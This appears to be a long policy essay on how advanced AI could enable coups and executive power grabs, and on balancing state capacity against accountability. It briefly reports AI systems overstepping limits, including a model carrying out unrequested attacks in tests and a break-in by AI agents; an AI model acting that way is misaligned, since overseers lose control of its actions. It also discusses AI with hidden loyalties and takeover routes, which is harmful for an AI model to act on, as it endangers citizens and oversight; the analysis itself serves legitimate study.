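Suppose a plot needs 50 people to cooperate, and each does so with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the plot needs only five people, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. On these assumptions, replacing 45 people with obedient machines makes full cooperation more than 100 times as likely.

But soldiers in a coup do not decide independently. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. Most of the officers he spoke to in Ghana said their political views had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, much like the one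 Weingast's citizens face when they decide whether to resist a ruler.

Suppose commander A likes a coup and commander B dislikes it, but the worst result for both is to end up on opposite sides. These payoffs are illustrative:

| | B joins the coup | B defends the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A defends the government** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

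If B thinks A will join the coup with probability p, his expected payoff is 2p from joining and 3(1 − p) from defending the government. He joins if p is more than 0.6, even though he opposes it. Similarly, A defends a government he dislikes if he thinks B is less than 40% likely to join.

Coup plotters rush to take over radio and television stations because they want to convince everyone that they have already won. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they have more influence over what the rest of the army believes. Singh also found no reason to think that coups fail more often when the public opposes them, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

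The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how a stronger side can lose. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and at the last moment they called off an attack on the parliament.

The historian Danny Orbach reviewed Singh's book and thought it underrated ideology and civilians. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts how junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936, and some senior officers sympathised with them until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy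 Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a case from Singh's own research, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the broadcasts but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

So a broadcast is only one influence on what officers do. But the emperor's order partly supports Singh, because every officer learned from it what the others were likely to do.

If all 50 people in the first example copied the same general, all of them would cooperate 90% of the time. The number of people is therefore a poor guide to whether a coup will succeed. AI could help plotters in a different way, because machines that obey one person would follow orders regardless of which side seemed likely to win. Human officers who saw those machines take the capital would also have good reason to expect the coup to succeed.

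### How AI could help plotters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three features of advanced AI that could make coups easier, even in established democracies. The paper considers systems much more capable than those of early 2025, which would outperform the best human experts in areas such as military planning and political strategy.

One danger is that AI systems might be openly loyal to an office-holder. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military machines obey him. Forethought imagines a country that hurriedly buys such machines because a rival is threatening it. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The machines may then carry out an illegal order from the head of state, even if nobody was planning a coup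 when they were bought.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while really serving someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are most likely to arrange this, because they control how the systems are made. It acknowledges that researchers had produced only crude, easily discovered versions, and that detection methods will improve too. But an auditor may have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to its systems.

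Even if every system were honest, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable ones. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies able to compete, and a company whose AI sped up its research could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading developers to secure their work or stop a race between them, which could make a coup easier. Managers of the remaining projects would have good reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from most employees, but a chief executive or senior official could demand an exemption.

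These dangers reinforce each other. For example, an executive whose AI staff obeyed only him would find it easier to give other systems hidden loyalties, because fewer employees would be able to object.

### Soldiers, executives and elected leaders

In a military coup, plotters use the state's own forces against its government. Forethought argues that plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other units did not intervene.

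People in an AI project, whether it belonged to a company or the state, would start with no authority over soldiers. They might gain it through systems that the armed forces had come to rely on, or build enough industry to produce their own weapons. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the official in charge of a national AI project gains control of the army's machines and surrounds the White House.

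A private army is less plausible. Christiano expects governments to notice and stop anyone who tries to build one. Forethought replies that building an army is visible today partly because it takes so many workers, and that automated design and manufacturing would need very few. But factories would still need land, electricity and raw materials, so a force large enough to threaten a major power would be hard to hide.

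An elected leader can also take power more slowly, by removing the limits on his power one at a time. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo called this executive aggrandizement. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* contrasts it with an executive coup, such as Peru's in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori shut down Congress and suspended the constitution. Bermeo found that executive coups had become rarer since the Cold War, as had coups whose leaders set no limit on how long they would rule. Executive aggrandizement and coups whose leaders promised to restore democracy had become more common.

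This slower route avoids the moment when every officer has to choose a side. Each change may look too small to resist, and a legislature or court has often approved it. Citizens therefore lack the obvious breach of the rules that, in Weingast's account, helps them act together.

### An automated civil service

An elected leader who has gathered new powers still needs officials to use them. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that this dependence has limited American presidents more than the Constitution has. The executive branch has nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies, while even a hard-working president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Officials can delay his orders, misinterpret them or not know what he wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing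 happened.

Many American judges and lawyers support the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks AI could make such control possible in practice. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could use it to check every memo and draft rule against his likely wishes, even on subjects he has never thought about, such as wetland permits and organic food labels.

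The government could also use AI to watch its own staff. Rozenshtein describes how in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up to cut federal spending and staff, asked federal employees what they had achieved that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. He points out that similar tools could search officials' messages for signs of disloyalty.

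AI would matter even more once it enforced the law. Suppose a tax office can audit only 2,000 of a country's 200,000 charities and campaign groups each year. If the president wants it to audit 5,000 groups that oppose him, the office would have to drop its other work and still could not finish that year. The auditors would also notice the pattern. With AI, the office could check all 200,000 groups and pursue only his opponents' violations. Each case might be legally sound, but the choice of targets would be an abuse of power.

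O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain how a government loses a check on illegal orders when it replaces officials, such as auditors, with AI. By default, the AI systems would obey orders and keep secrets. American officials have reasons to refuse illegal orders, since the law protects those who refuse and a later president may prosecute those who obey. Officials also have consciences, and some talk to journalists or investigators, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

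One weakness of this argument is that officials can also obstruct lawful policies, and voters who chose a president for those policies have reason to complain. Rozenshtein himself thinks AI could make government faster, fairer and less biased. But an AI system obeys a president equally whether he is carrying out his election promises or punishing his critics, unless its developers have built in a way to tell the two apart.

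### How often do democracies fall?

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In PRI's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022), Singh says some countries are especially vulnerable because they have had successful coups recently, are poor, and have governments that are neither very democratic nor very authoritarian.

Six coups succeeded within a year in 2021 and 2022, mostly in Africa. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh argued that they happened to occur close together in places already prone to coups, and did not spread from one country to the next. He thought international norms against coups had weakened, but he did not expect coups to return to Cold War levels.

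Rich democracies have been much safer. *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, by Adam Przeworski and three colleagues (1996), used data from 1950 to 1990 to estimate how long democracies last at different income levels. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 a year, in 1985 dollars, could expect to last about 8.5 years. This rose to 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and to 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy richer than Argentina in the mid-1970s, at about $6,000, had collapsed. 80,000 Hours also notes that mature democracies almost never have coups.

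But wealth gives less protection against gradual decline. Hungary was a liberal democracy with an income well above Argentina's old level when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as having been an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but doesn't meet basic democratic standards.

The report comes from V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, down from a peak of 95 democracies in 2016. More alarmingly, of the 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025, 28 had been democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54%) had already become autocracies.

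Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. The 54% figure does not quite support this, because it covers only declines still under way and so leaves out countries such as Brazil and Poland, which had started to recover. It also includes eight democracies whose decline V-Dem had identified only that year or the year before, and some may still break down.

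The United States lost its V-Dem rating as a liberal democracy in 2025, though V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy and found its elections largely unaffected. V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls since 2000, five after military coups and one after a president's self-coup in Tunisia. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that the experts behind such ratings may have become more pessimistic, since more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little sign of a worldwide decline.

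These rates are a reasonable starting point while soldiers and officials are human, but they may be a poor guide to a state that has automated much of their work. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines would not behave this way unless somebody designed them to. Wealth that came from AI instead of skilled workers might also give less protection against coups, as oil wealth does. The richest countries have had the lowest risk of coups, but they are likely to be among the first to automate their armies.

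### Which premises have evidence?

Some parts of the argument describe things that have already happened, while others are predictions:

| Premise | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Soldiers choose sides partly by guessing what others will do** | Observed, though much of the detailed evidence is from Ghana |
| **Elected leaders can gradually dismantle the limits on their power** | Observed in Hungary and elsewhere |
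| **Developers can train an AI system to deceive its users about its aims** | Observed in experiments, in crude forms |
| **Governments use AI in their administration** | Observed, but mostly without replacing officials |
| **AI can replace most soldiers and officials** | Forecast |
| **Auditors would miss a sophisticated hidden loyalty** | Forecast |
| **One AI project will get far ahead of the rest** | Forecast |

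A military coup carried out by machines depends on the first of these forecasts, and a takeover by people in an AI project depends mostly on the other two. An elected leader would need much less new technology to capture the state. Rozenshtein believes that AI available today or in the next few years would be enough for everything he describes.

It is hard to measure how far governments have already adopted AI. In April 2026, the US executive branch listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But in a list like this, a tool that summarises documents counts the same as one that chooses whom to investigate. A month later, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

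### Why a takeover might fail

Armies tend to be cautious about weapons they do not fully control. Forethought expects competition with other countries to overcome this caution, especially in a crisis, when warnings about a coup would sound speculative. That is plausible, but its point that a few battalions can be enough for a coup is less convincing. Small forces have won because the rest of the army stood aside, and a small automated force would still have to persuade thousands of human soldiers that resistance was hopeless. Slow adoption by the army would do little to stop an elected leader who was mainly automating tax offices and police departments.

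Rival institutions might have powerful AI of their own, but this would help only if their systems were independent. Suppose five agencies buy AI from five suppliers, and each system has a 10% chance of secretly serving someone else. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five systems are compromised is 1 in 100,000. If all five agencies use the same system, the chance is 10%. Agencies that answer to the same president also provide less protection than courts, companies and local governments that do not.

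Some of these outsiders have already resisted the executive branch. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute (O'Keefe 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). The ruling was only temporary, but it shows that a supplier can still challenge the government in court.

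AI systems might also refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do. Soldiers decide individually, whereas copies of the same AI system would probably all refuse or all obey. If a system has a 90% chance of obeying an illegal order, 50 identical copies might all obey it 90% of the time. If 50 soldiers each had the same 90% chance but decided independently, they would all obey only about 0.5% of the time. A well-designed system could refuse illegal orders much more reliably than soldiers do, but if the system is badly designed, every copy could obey them.

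Designing a system to refuse illegal orders is difficult because the law is often unclear, particularly in a constitutional crisis when officials disagree about who is in charge. Current systems do not even stay reliably within their instructions. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that no one had requested. Refusals would also do little to stop an elected leader whose party had changed the law so that his orders were legal.

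Finally, officials might notice a plot and warn the public. Automation would leave fewer people to do so, but a president could not replace thousands of officials without anyone noticing. It is harder to get people to act on what they know. Turkish crowds could respond in 2016 because the coup was obvious and happened in one night. In Hungary, journalists and opposition politicians warned about each new restriction for years, and the country still became an autocracy.

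## Can a state be both strong and constrained?

A state that can stop an AI race also gives more power to anyone who captures it. *The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) argues that a strong state can still leave people free if society grows strong along with it. More surprisingly, the book also claims that states become most capable when their people can resist them.

### Four kinds of Leviathan

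The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state Leviathan, after a biblical sea monster. Acemoglu and Robinson use his term to describe four kinds of state. An Absent Leviathan barely exists, as in Somalia for much of its recent history. A Paper Leviathan, such as Colombia, has a constitution and ministries but cannot enforce its decisions in much of the country. A Despotic Leviathan, such as China, dominates a weak society. A Shackled Leviathan, such as the United Kingdom, is strong but faces a society strong enough to control it.

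A graph can show the power of society along the bottom and the power of the state up the side. Shackled Leviathans occupy the narrow corridor, a band around the diagonal where the two are roughly equal. Despotic states lie above the corridor, and absent and paper states lie below it.

In Mann's terms, a Shackled Leviathan has high infrastructural power and low despotic power. Acemoglu and Robinson explain how a country gets there through the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that everyone has to run just to stay where they are. Britain in the 1830s is an example. Mass protest helped win the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. In 1834 Parliament centralised poor relief, which extended the state's reach and angered many workers. By 1838 the Chartists were demanding the vote for all men.

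A strong society without a state does not make people free either. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a "cage of norms", in which the customs of a clan or caste control whom people marry and what work they do, and nobody can appeal to a court. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes their book but accepts that this is probably one of the most serious arguments against anarchy.

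### A contest between state and society

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turned the theory into a formal model with two players, the elite and society. The elite controls the state, which has capacity s. Society's capacity to organise and act together is x. Both capacities lie between 0 and 1 and decay unless the players keep investing in them.

The two sides fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if s ≥ x + σ, where s is the elite's capacity, x is the other side's, and σ is luck. Adding capacity raises either side's chance of winning at a rate of h(s − x), where h is the probability density of σ. This rate is highest when the sides are evenly matched, just as a few extra votes matter most in a close election. If one side is far ahead, neither gains much by investing.

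Building capacity is also harder at the start, when a state has no trained tax collectors or a movement has no national organisation. The model therefore adds a cost for any side whose capacity is below a threshold γ. Away from the limits of 0 and 1, a side's capacity grows when

h(s − x) > m + max(γ − own capacity, 0),

where m is the ordinary cost of a little more capacity, measured at the rate of investment that just offsets decay.

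The model has three stable outcomes. In an inclusive state, which corresponds to the Shackled Leviathan, the capacities of the state and society both rise to 1. In a despotic state, society's capacity falls to 0 and the state's settles below 1. In a weak state, the state's capacity falls to 0 and society's settles below 1. The despotic state is less capable than the inclusive one because an elite that already dominates society has little reason to keep building the state's capacity.

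The same event can push two countries in opposite directions, depending on where they start. As an illustration, suppose that h is 1 minus the gap between the two capacities, m is 0.4 and γ is 0.3, and that a war forces each government to add 0.3 to its capacity.

| | Society | State before the war | Outcome without the war | State after the war | Outcome with the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 0.5 | 0.05 | Weak: the state falls to 0 | 0.35 | Inclusive: both reach 1 |
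| **Country B** | 0.2 | 0.5 | Inclusive: both reach 1 | 0.8 | Despotic: the state settles at 0.6 |

Before the war, society in country B gains 0.7 and loses 0.5 by building a little more capacity, so it keeps organising. After the war it would gain only 0.4 for the same loss, so it stops organising. The war makes B's state stronger at first but leaves it weaker in the long run than it would have been without the war.

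This result depends on the players being impatient. In the basic model, each generation cares only about its own contest. When Acemoglu and Robinson let the players look ahead, they found the same three outcomes if the players were impatient enough. If the players were patient enough, only the inclusive state was stable, and every country reached it wherever it started.

### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

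The same paper tests the model on three European histories. In 1291, men from three Swiss valleys swore to defend each other and to accept no judge from outside. More cantons then joined them because of the threat from the Habsburg dukes of Austria, and the confederation built a state while keeping the local assemblies that checked its power.

In Brandenburg-Prussia, the ruler Frederick William had to negotiate taxes with assemblies called Estates. In 1653 the Estates granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money himself, and in return he exempted the nobles from tax. He then used his new officials to tax without the Estates' consent and had leading opponents arrested or intimidated. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

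Montenegro's clans resisted having a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and in 1860 a member of one of them assassinated him. Wars with the Ottomans encouraged the clans to cooperate, but not enough to create a central government.

If the model is right, Switzerland should have ended up with a more capable state than Prussia. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes were about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. But the Swiss figure is partly a guess. The Swiss central government collected only about 1.8%, and Acemoglu and Robinson could find no figures for what the cantons collected at the time, so they relied on data from 1965 onwards, when local taxes were still several times larger than federal ones.

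Taxes are also only one measure of state capacity. Despotic Prussia would rank well ahead on military strength. It had at least a quarter of its men on its recruitment rolls after 1733, and it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

A deeper weakness is that nobody can observe the corridor's boundaries. Acemoglu and Robinson call it "plausible" that Prussia started in or near the inclusive region and that the Thirty Years War pushed it out. If Prussia had become a republic, the same starting position would have fitted that outcome too. Their prediction that China will find it very hard to become an inclusive state is a better test because they made it in advance, but it has no deadline.

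### Asking language models to place countries

*The Narrow Corridor* does not plot any country's path, partly because scoring centuries of history takes so much judgment. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, used AI to do the scoring. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that had changed the power of the state or society. It then scored the power of each from 0 to 10 against written descriptions, with access to its scores for earlier decades. Four models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba scored twelve countries for about $15 in total.

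Many of the paths looked as the theory predicts. Britain's state and society grew together, and Chile left the corridor after its 1973 coup and returned after 1990. Songhori counted Zambia as the only country outside its expected region. These are the final scores that one model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave to six of the countries:

| | Expected type | Society | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | Shackled | 8.0 | 8.5 |
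| **Zambia** | Paper | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| **Colombia** | Paper | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| **Lebanon** | Paper | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| **Somalia** | Absent | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| **DR Congo** | Absent | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The Congo's two scores are equal, so it sits on the diagonal, and Colombia's are nearly as close together as India's. Songhori still classifies the Congo as an Absent Leviathan because both its scores are low, and Colombia as a Paper Leviathan because its state never became very strong. Songhori sets no numerical boundary for the corridor, so these classifications are as flexible as Acemoglu and Robinson's reading of Prussia.

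Songhori also compared the scores with V-Dem's expert ratings. The two usually moved in the same direction from one decade to the next on the power of society, though often only loosely. They mostly did not match on the power of the state. The comparison itself may explain this, because the V-Dem measure covers control over territory, which established states have had throughout. Even the weak Iranian state of the 1880s gets a high rating.

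The four models agreed moderately well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.68 on changes in state power. The paper gives the score for society as 0.70 in one place and 0.66 in another. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Translating the prompts into five other languages made little difference.

None of this shows that the scores are accurate. The models were almost certainly trained on V-Dem's data, as Songhori acknowledges, and probably on a great deal of writing about the book. The scoring prompt also names the book. In its answer about Britain in the 1830s, one model cited Acemoglu and Robinson's use of the period as an example of a country in the corridor, so it may have been repeating their verdict.

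Such scores are useful for checking whether a method gives consistent results and for finding cases that need an expert, such as changes in India's state, on which the models barely agreed. A real test of the theory would have to hide the names of the book and the country from the models, or ask them to predict changes that happened after they were trained.

### Who counts as society?

In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, Dixit (2021) argued that Acemoglu and Robinson should divide "state" and "society" into their component groups and address examples that contradict their thesis. The first point matters for AI because society includes both the company that owns the most capable systems and the clerk it has made redundant. If the company can defy the government and the clerk cannot, society may look strong while most people have no influence. The state can also be divided, as when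 a president and a court are fighting each other.

McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, complains that Acemoglu and Robinson are too keen on bigger government, neglect ideas, and confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. The last point is important. Even if every free country has a balance between state and society, creating that balance might not make a country free, because two equally strong sides could instead fight a civil war.

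The theory is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous changes than for measuring how close a country is to the edge.

### How AI could upset the balance

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at all decision-making tasks. They argue that AGI could give the state so much control that it becomes despotic, or give private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them.

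Whether a state can be both strong and constrained depends heavily on how easily it can observe and record its society, which the political scientist James C. Scott called "legibility". AI could analyse camera footage, payments and messages as they come in, and notice far more than human officials do. But people could also use AI to hide their money behind complicated structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government could follow.

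Cheap monitoring could also change the effect of existing laws. Many laws are tolerable only because officials do not enforce them every time. American drivers, for example, often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but rarely punished. Tesla's self-driving software did the same, and in 2022 the federal regulator made the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues worry about similarly strict enforcement against people, though they think it might also force legislators to fix bad laws.

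AI could make officials fairer too. The American tax authority has audited many low-income families because their returns are simple enough for a basic automated system to check. A better system could account for a family's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But better software helps only if officials act on its results. In one field trial, an AI system correctly identified fake firms, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up.

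AI may also weaken the most reassuring result in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that despotic states end up less capable. In country B, the despotic state stops building capacity at 0.6, where the benefit of adding more no longer exceeds the cost of 0.4. If AI cut that cost to 0.2, the state would settle at 0.8. The despot's incentive to build capacity would still be weak, but the lower cost would make it enough to justify building more.

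Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, explores the opposite danger in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He asks what would happen if AI changed the economy quickly while the US government stayed as slow as it is now. He uses the taxi trade as his model. Cities had regulated taxis for decades, but in New York their share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as people switched to ride-sharing apps, which checked drivers through ratings.

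Hammond imagines this happening to much of government. In his scenario for the early 2030s, tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants complicate everyone's returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses turn to private AI judges. Later, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and surveillance networks, and cities become company towns. By the 2040s, most countries are police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies whose governments have adopted AI well. The United States has become a patchwork of private jurisdictions.

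Hammond calls this techno-feudalism. It would not necessarily feel oppressive, because people already accept strict private rules in airports and casinos and can go elsewhere if they dislike them. But the only safe city in a region would be harder to leave than a casino, and he notes that private organisations do not have to respect people's rights as governments do.

Events in 2026 only partly support this account. The White House Accord left companies to hire their own auditors, which is a small step towards private regulation. But the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, so it can still act quickly against a leading company. Hammond also assumed that the largest models would be easy to control, but the break-in by OpenAI's agents makes that harder to believe.

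### How much capacity is worth having?

A simple formula shows how the two dangers interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Suppose a country's loss is

L = 10e^(−c) + 5c(1 − a),

where c is state capacity and a is accountability, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The harm from failed coordination, 10e^(−c), shrinks as the state becomes more capable. The harm from abuse of power, 5c(1 − a), grows with capacity but shrinks with accountability.

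The best capacity is the point at which a little more would prevent as much harm as it caused. This happens when 10e^(−c) = 5(1 − a), so c = ln(2/(1 − a)). Better accountability therefore justifies a more capable state. With no accountability, the best capacity is 0.69 and the loss is 8.5. With accountability of 0.8, the best capacity rises to 2.30 and the loss falls to 3.3.

A state with capacity but no accountability can be worse than no state at all. At a capacity of 2.30, such a state produces a loss of 12.5, compared with 10 for having no state.

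So far, the formula treats accountability as fixed. But automating the police and civil service could increase capacity while removing people who might refuse an illegal order. Suppose accountability starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.2 for each unit of capacity, so that a = 0.8 − 0.2c. The results change a great deal:

| | Capacity | Accountability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best choice if accountability stays at 0.8** | 2.30 | 0.80 | 3.3 |
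| **Best choice if capacity erodes accountability** | 1.12 | 0.58 | 5.6 |
| **Building 2.30 without expecting the erosion** | 2.30 | 0.34 | 8.6 |

A government that ignored the erosion would do slightly worse than the best state with no accountability at all.

Under the Red Queen effect, accountability instead rises with the state's capacity. If it rose by 0.05 for each unit of capacity until it was complete, every increase in capacity would reduce the loss. So the case for a stronger state depends heavily on how citizens respond as it grows. Taxes and conscription gave people both a reason to organise and something to withhold. Automation could give them the same reason to organise while taking away their leverage.

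A greater danger from AI would also justify more capacity. This can be true even under a bad government, although the result would still not be good. If the possible harm from failed coordination tripled from 10 to 30, the best capacity would rise by 1.10 at any fixed level of accountability. But the loss would still be 14.0 in a state with no accountability, compared with 4.4 in a state with accountability of 0.8.

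### Anarchy or concentrated power

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that people who worry about AI were dividing into two camps. One camp fears anarchy, in which AI lets small groups cause enormous harm, for example with biological weapons, so its members want central control. The other fears concentrated power, in which a few officials, companies or countries use AI to control everyone else, so its members want access to AI spread widely.

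Ngo traced the two views to different complaints about the modern world. Some people want more oversight because technology lets a few talented people affect billions. Others distrust any new agency because government rules and paperwork keep growing. He associated central control with Democrats and the East Coast, and decentralisation with Republicans and Silicon Valley, and said he leaned towards decentralisation himself.

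Each camp has a good reply to the other. Central control of AI could be far more dangerous than control of a social media feed, because it could shape how everyone in a country uses AI. But spreading AI widely also helps the few people who want to commit mass murder, and Bostrom's argument is that one of them may be enough. (Who should have access to the most capable systems is a separate question.)

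The political labels fit less well. Many people on the left have long objected to the power of large technology companies, and a Republican administration restricted Anthropic's models.

The two camps also disagree less than it may seem. In the formula, one is worried about 10e^(−c) and the other about the harm from abuse, 5c(1 − a). If accountability (a) is fixed, reducing one harm increases the other, but greater accountability reduces abuse without weakening the state. Ngo similarly wants rules for AI to have checks and balances as strong as those in the US Constitution, and thinks an agency with a veto over new systems would not be enough.

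### The libertarian case

Some people doubt that accountability can ever keep up, so they want to deny the state new powers altogether. *Misalignment by design*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the greatest danger may be government becoming more powerful through AI. Often, only the expense has stopped governments from monitoring and managing millions of people. AI removes that obstacle, and the institute expects immense political pressure to use the new ability.

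The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks that existing laws against fraud, negligence and coercion can deal with harm from AI, so no new agency is needed. It also treats government funding as a form of control, because a company that relies on subsidies or government contracts has to please officials even if no regulation requires it. The second part of its essay extends the argument to data centres and power supplies, which the institute wants to keep in private hands so that the state cannot use them as choke points.

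The institute opposes a basic income for similar reasons. It expects competition to make goods cheaper and people more independent, whereas it expects state payments to make people depend on whoever allocates them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that such payments would give a government leverage over its citizens. But cheap goods are of little use to people with no income, and the institute does not explain how people would earn one if AI could do their jobs for less.

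The best objection to the wider argument is that liability law does little to prevent catastrophes. Under the formula, a state with no accountability should have no capacity only if the possible harm from failed coordination is 5 or less, rather than 10. The libertarian case is therefore strongest if AI races and cheap weapons are minor problems.

Libertarians can reply that officials have an incentive to exaggerate such dangers, and that emergency powers often outlast the emergency. This is a good argument for narrow powers that expire, but a weaker one for having no such powers, because private property and liability also depend on courts that can enforce their rulings. If those courts cannot keep up, the result may look more like Hammond's company towns than a free market.

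Refusing to regulate AI companies also does not stop the government from using AI itself. The institute recognises this danger and criticises the lack of attention to military AI in the debate. But if a legislature rejected safety inspections and did nothing else, police forces could still buy surveillance systems under their existing powers.

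## Who should control the most capable AI?

Private companies own most of the world's most capable AI systems. Governments could regulate those companies or replace them with a single national project. Several countries could also run the systems together, or developers could share the technology so widely that nobody controls it.

The table compares these arrangements on whether each could slow a race, how well it would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), how many independent bodies could block a dangerous use, and how easily people could change the arrangement if it went wrong.

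| | Slowing a race | Security | Independent vetoes | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several regulated companies** | Possible with a capable regulator | Uneven | Many over each company, few over the state | Fairly easy |
| **One government-led project** | Easy at home, uncertain abroad | Probably better, but a bigger target | Few | Hard once the project is powerful |
| **Wide diffusion** | Very hard | None for published models | Almost none, since no holder can stop the rest | Nobody can recall a published model |
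| **An international body** | Best, if the main rivals join | Depends on its members | One for each member that can block a decision | Slow, or impossible under a world state |

Control by several regulated companies looks like the best arrangement for now, mainly because a country that chooses it can still switch to another later. But it requires a regulator that can make all the leading companies slow down together, and in 2026 the US government restricted companies only one at a time.

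### Many developers, few suppliers

Companies that compete to build frontier AI depend on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on those chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. At about the same time, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 30% of the cloud computing market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

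Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. In the United States, they call a market highly concentrated if the total is more than 1,800. Chipmaking is far above that threshold, since TSMC's 70% share alone contributes 70² = 4,900. Cloud computing falls just short of it. The three cloud companies contribute 30² + 20² + 13² = 1,469, and the total would be about 1,600 if every other provider had 4%.

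Market shares are less useful for frontier models, because the leaders change often. But Stanford's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in large AI clusters in 2025, up from 40% in 2019.

This narrow supply chain helps regulators because chips are easier to track than software. It also makes the companies less independent than they appear, since one government could cut off chips to all of them.

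Companies and states can also make each other stronger. Maanya Singh and Anka Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, classify their dealings by who acts and what effect this has on the other's power:

| | Strengthens the other | Weakens the other |
|---|---|---|
| **The state acts** | The Trump administration repeals AI rules and promotes Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | The European Union audits large online platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their turnover |
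| **The company acts** | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, censors its models and supplies technology for state surveillance | Meta's platforms spread Russian disinformation to American voters |

One company can appear in several places in Singh and Reuel's scheme. Meta's platforms also gave young Russians news that their government wanted to hide, until Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power, so their scheme cannot show whether states or companies are gaining power overall. The most dangerous cases for citizens may be those where a state and a company strengthen each other, because neither has much reason to expose the other's abuses.

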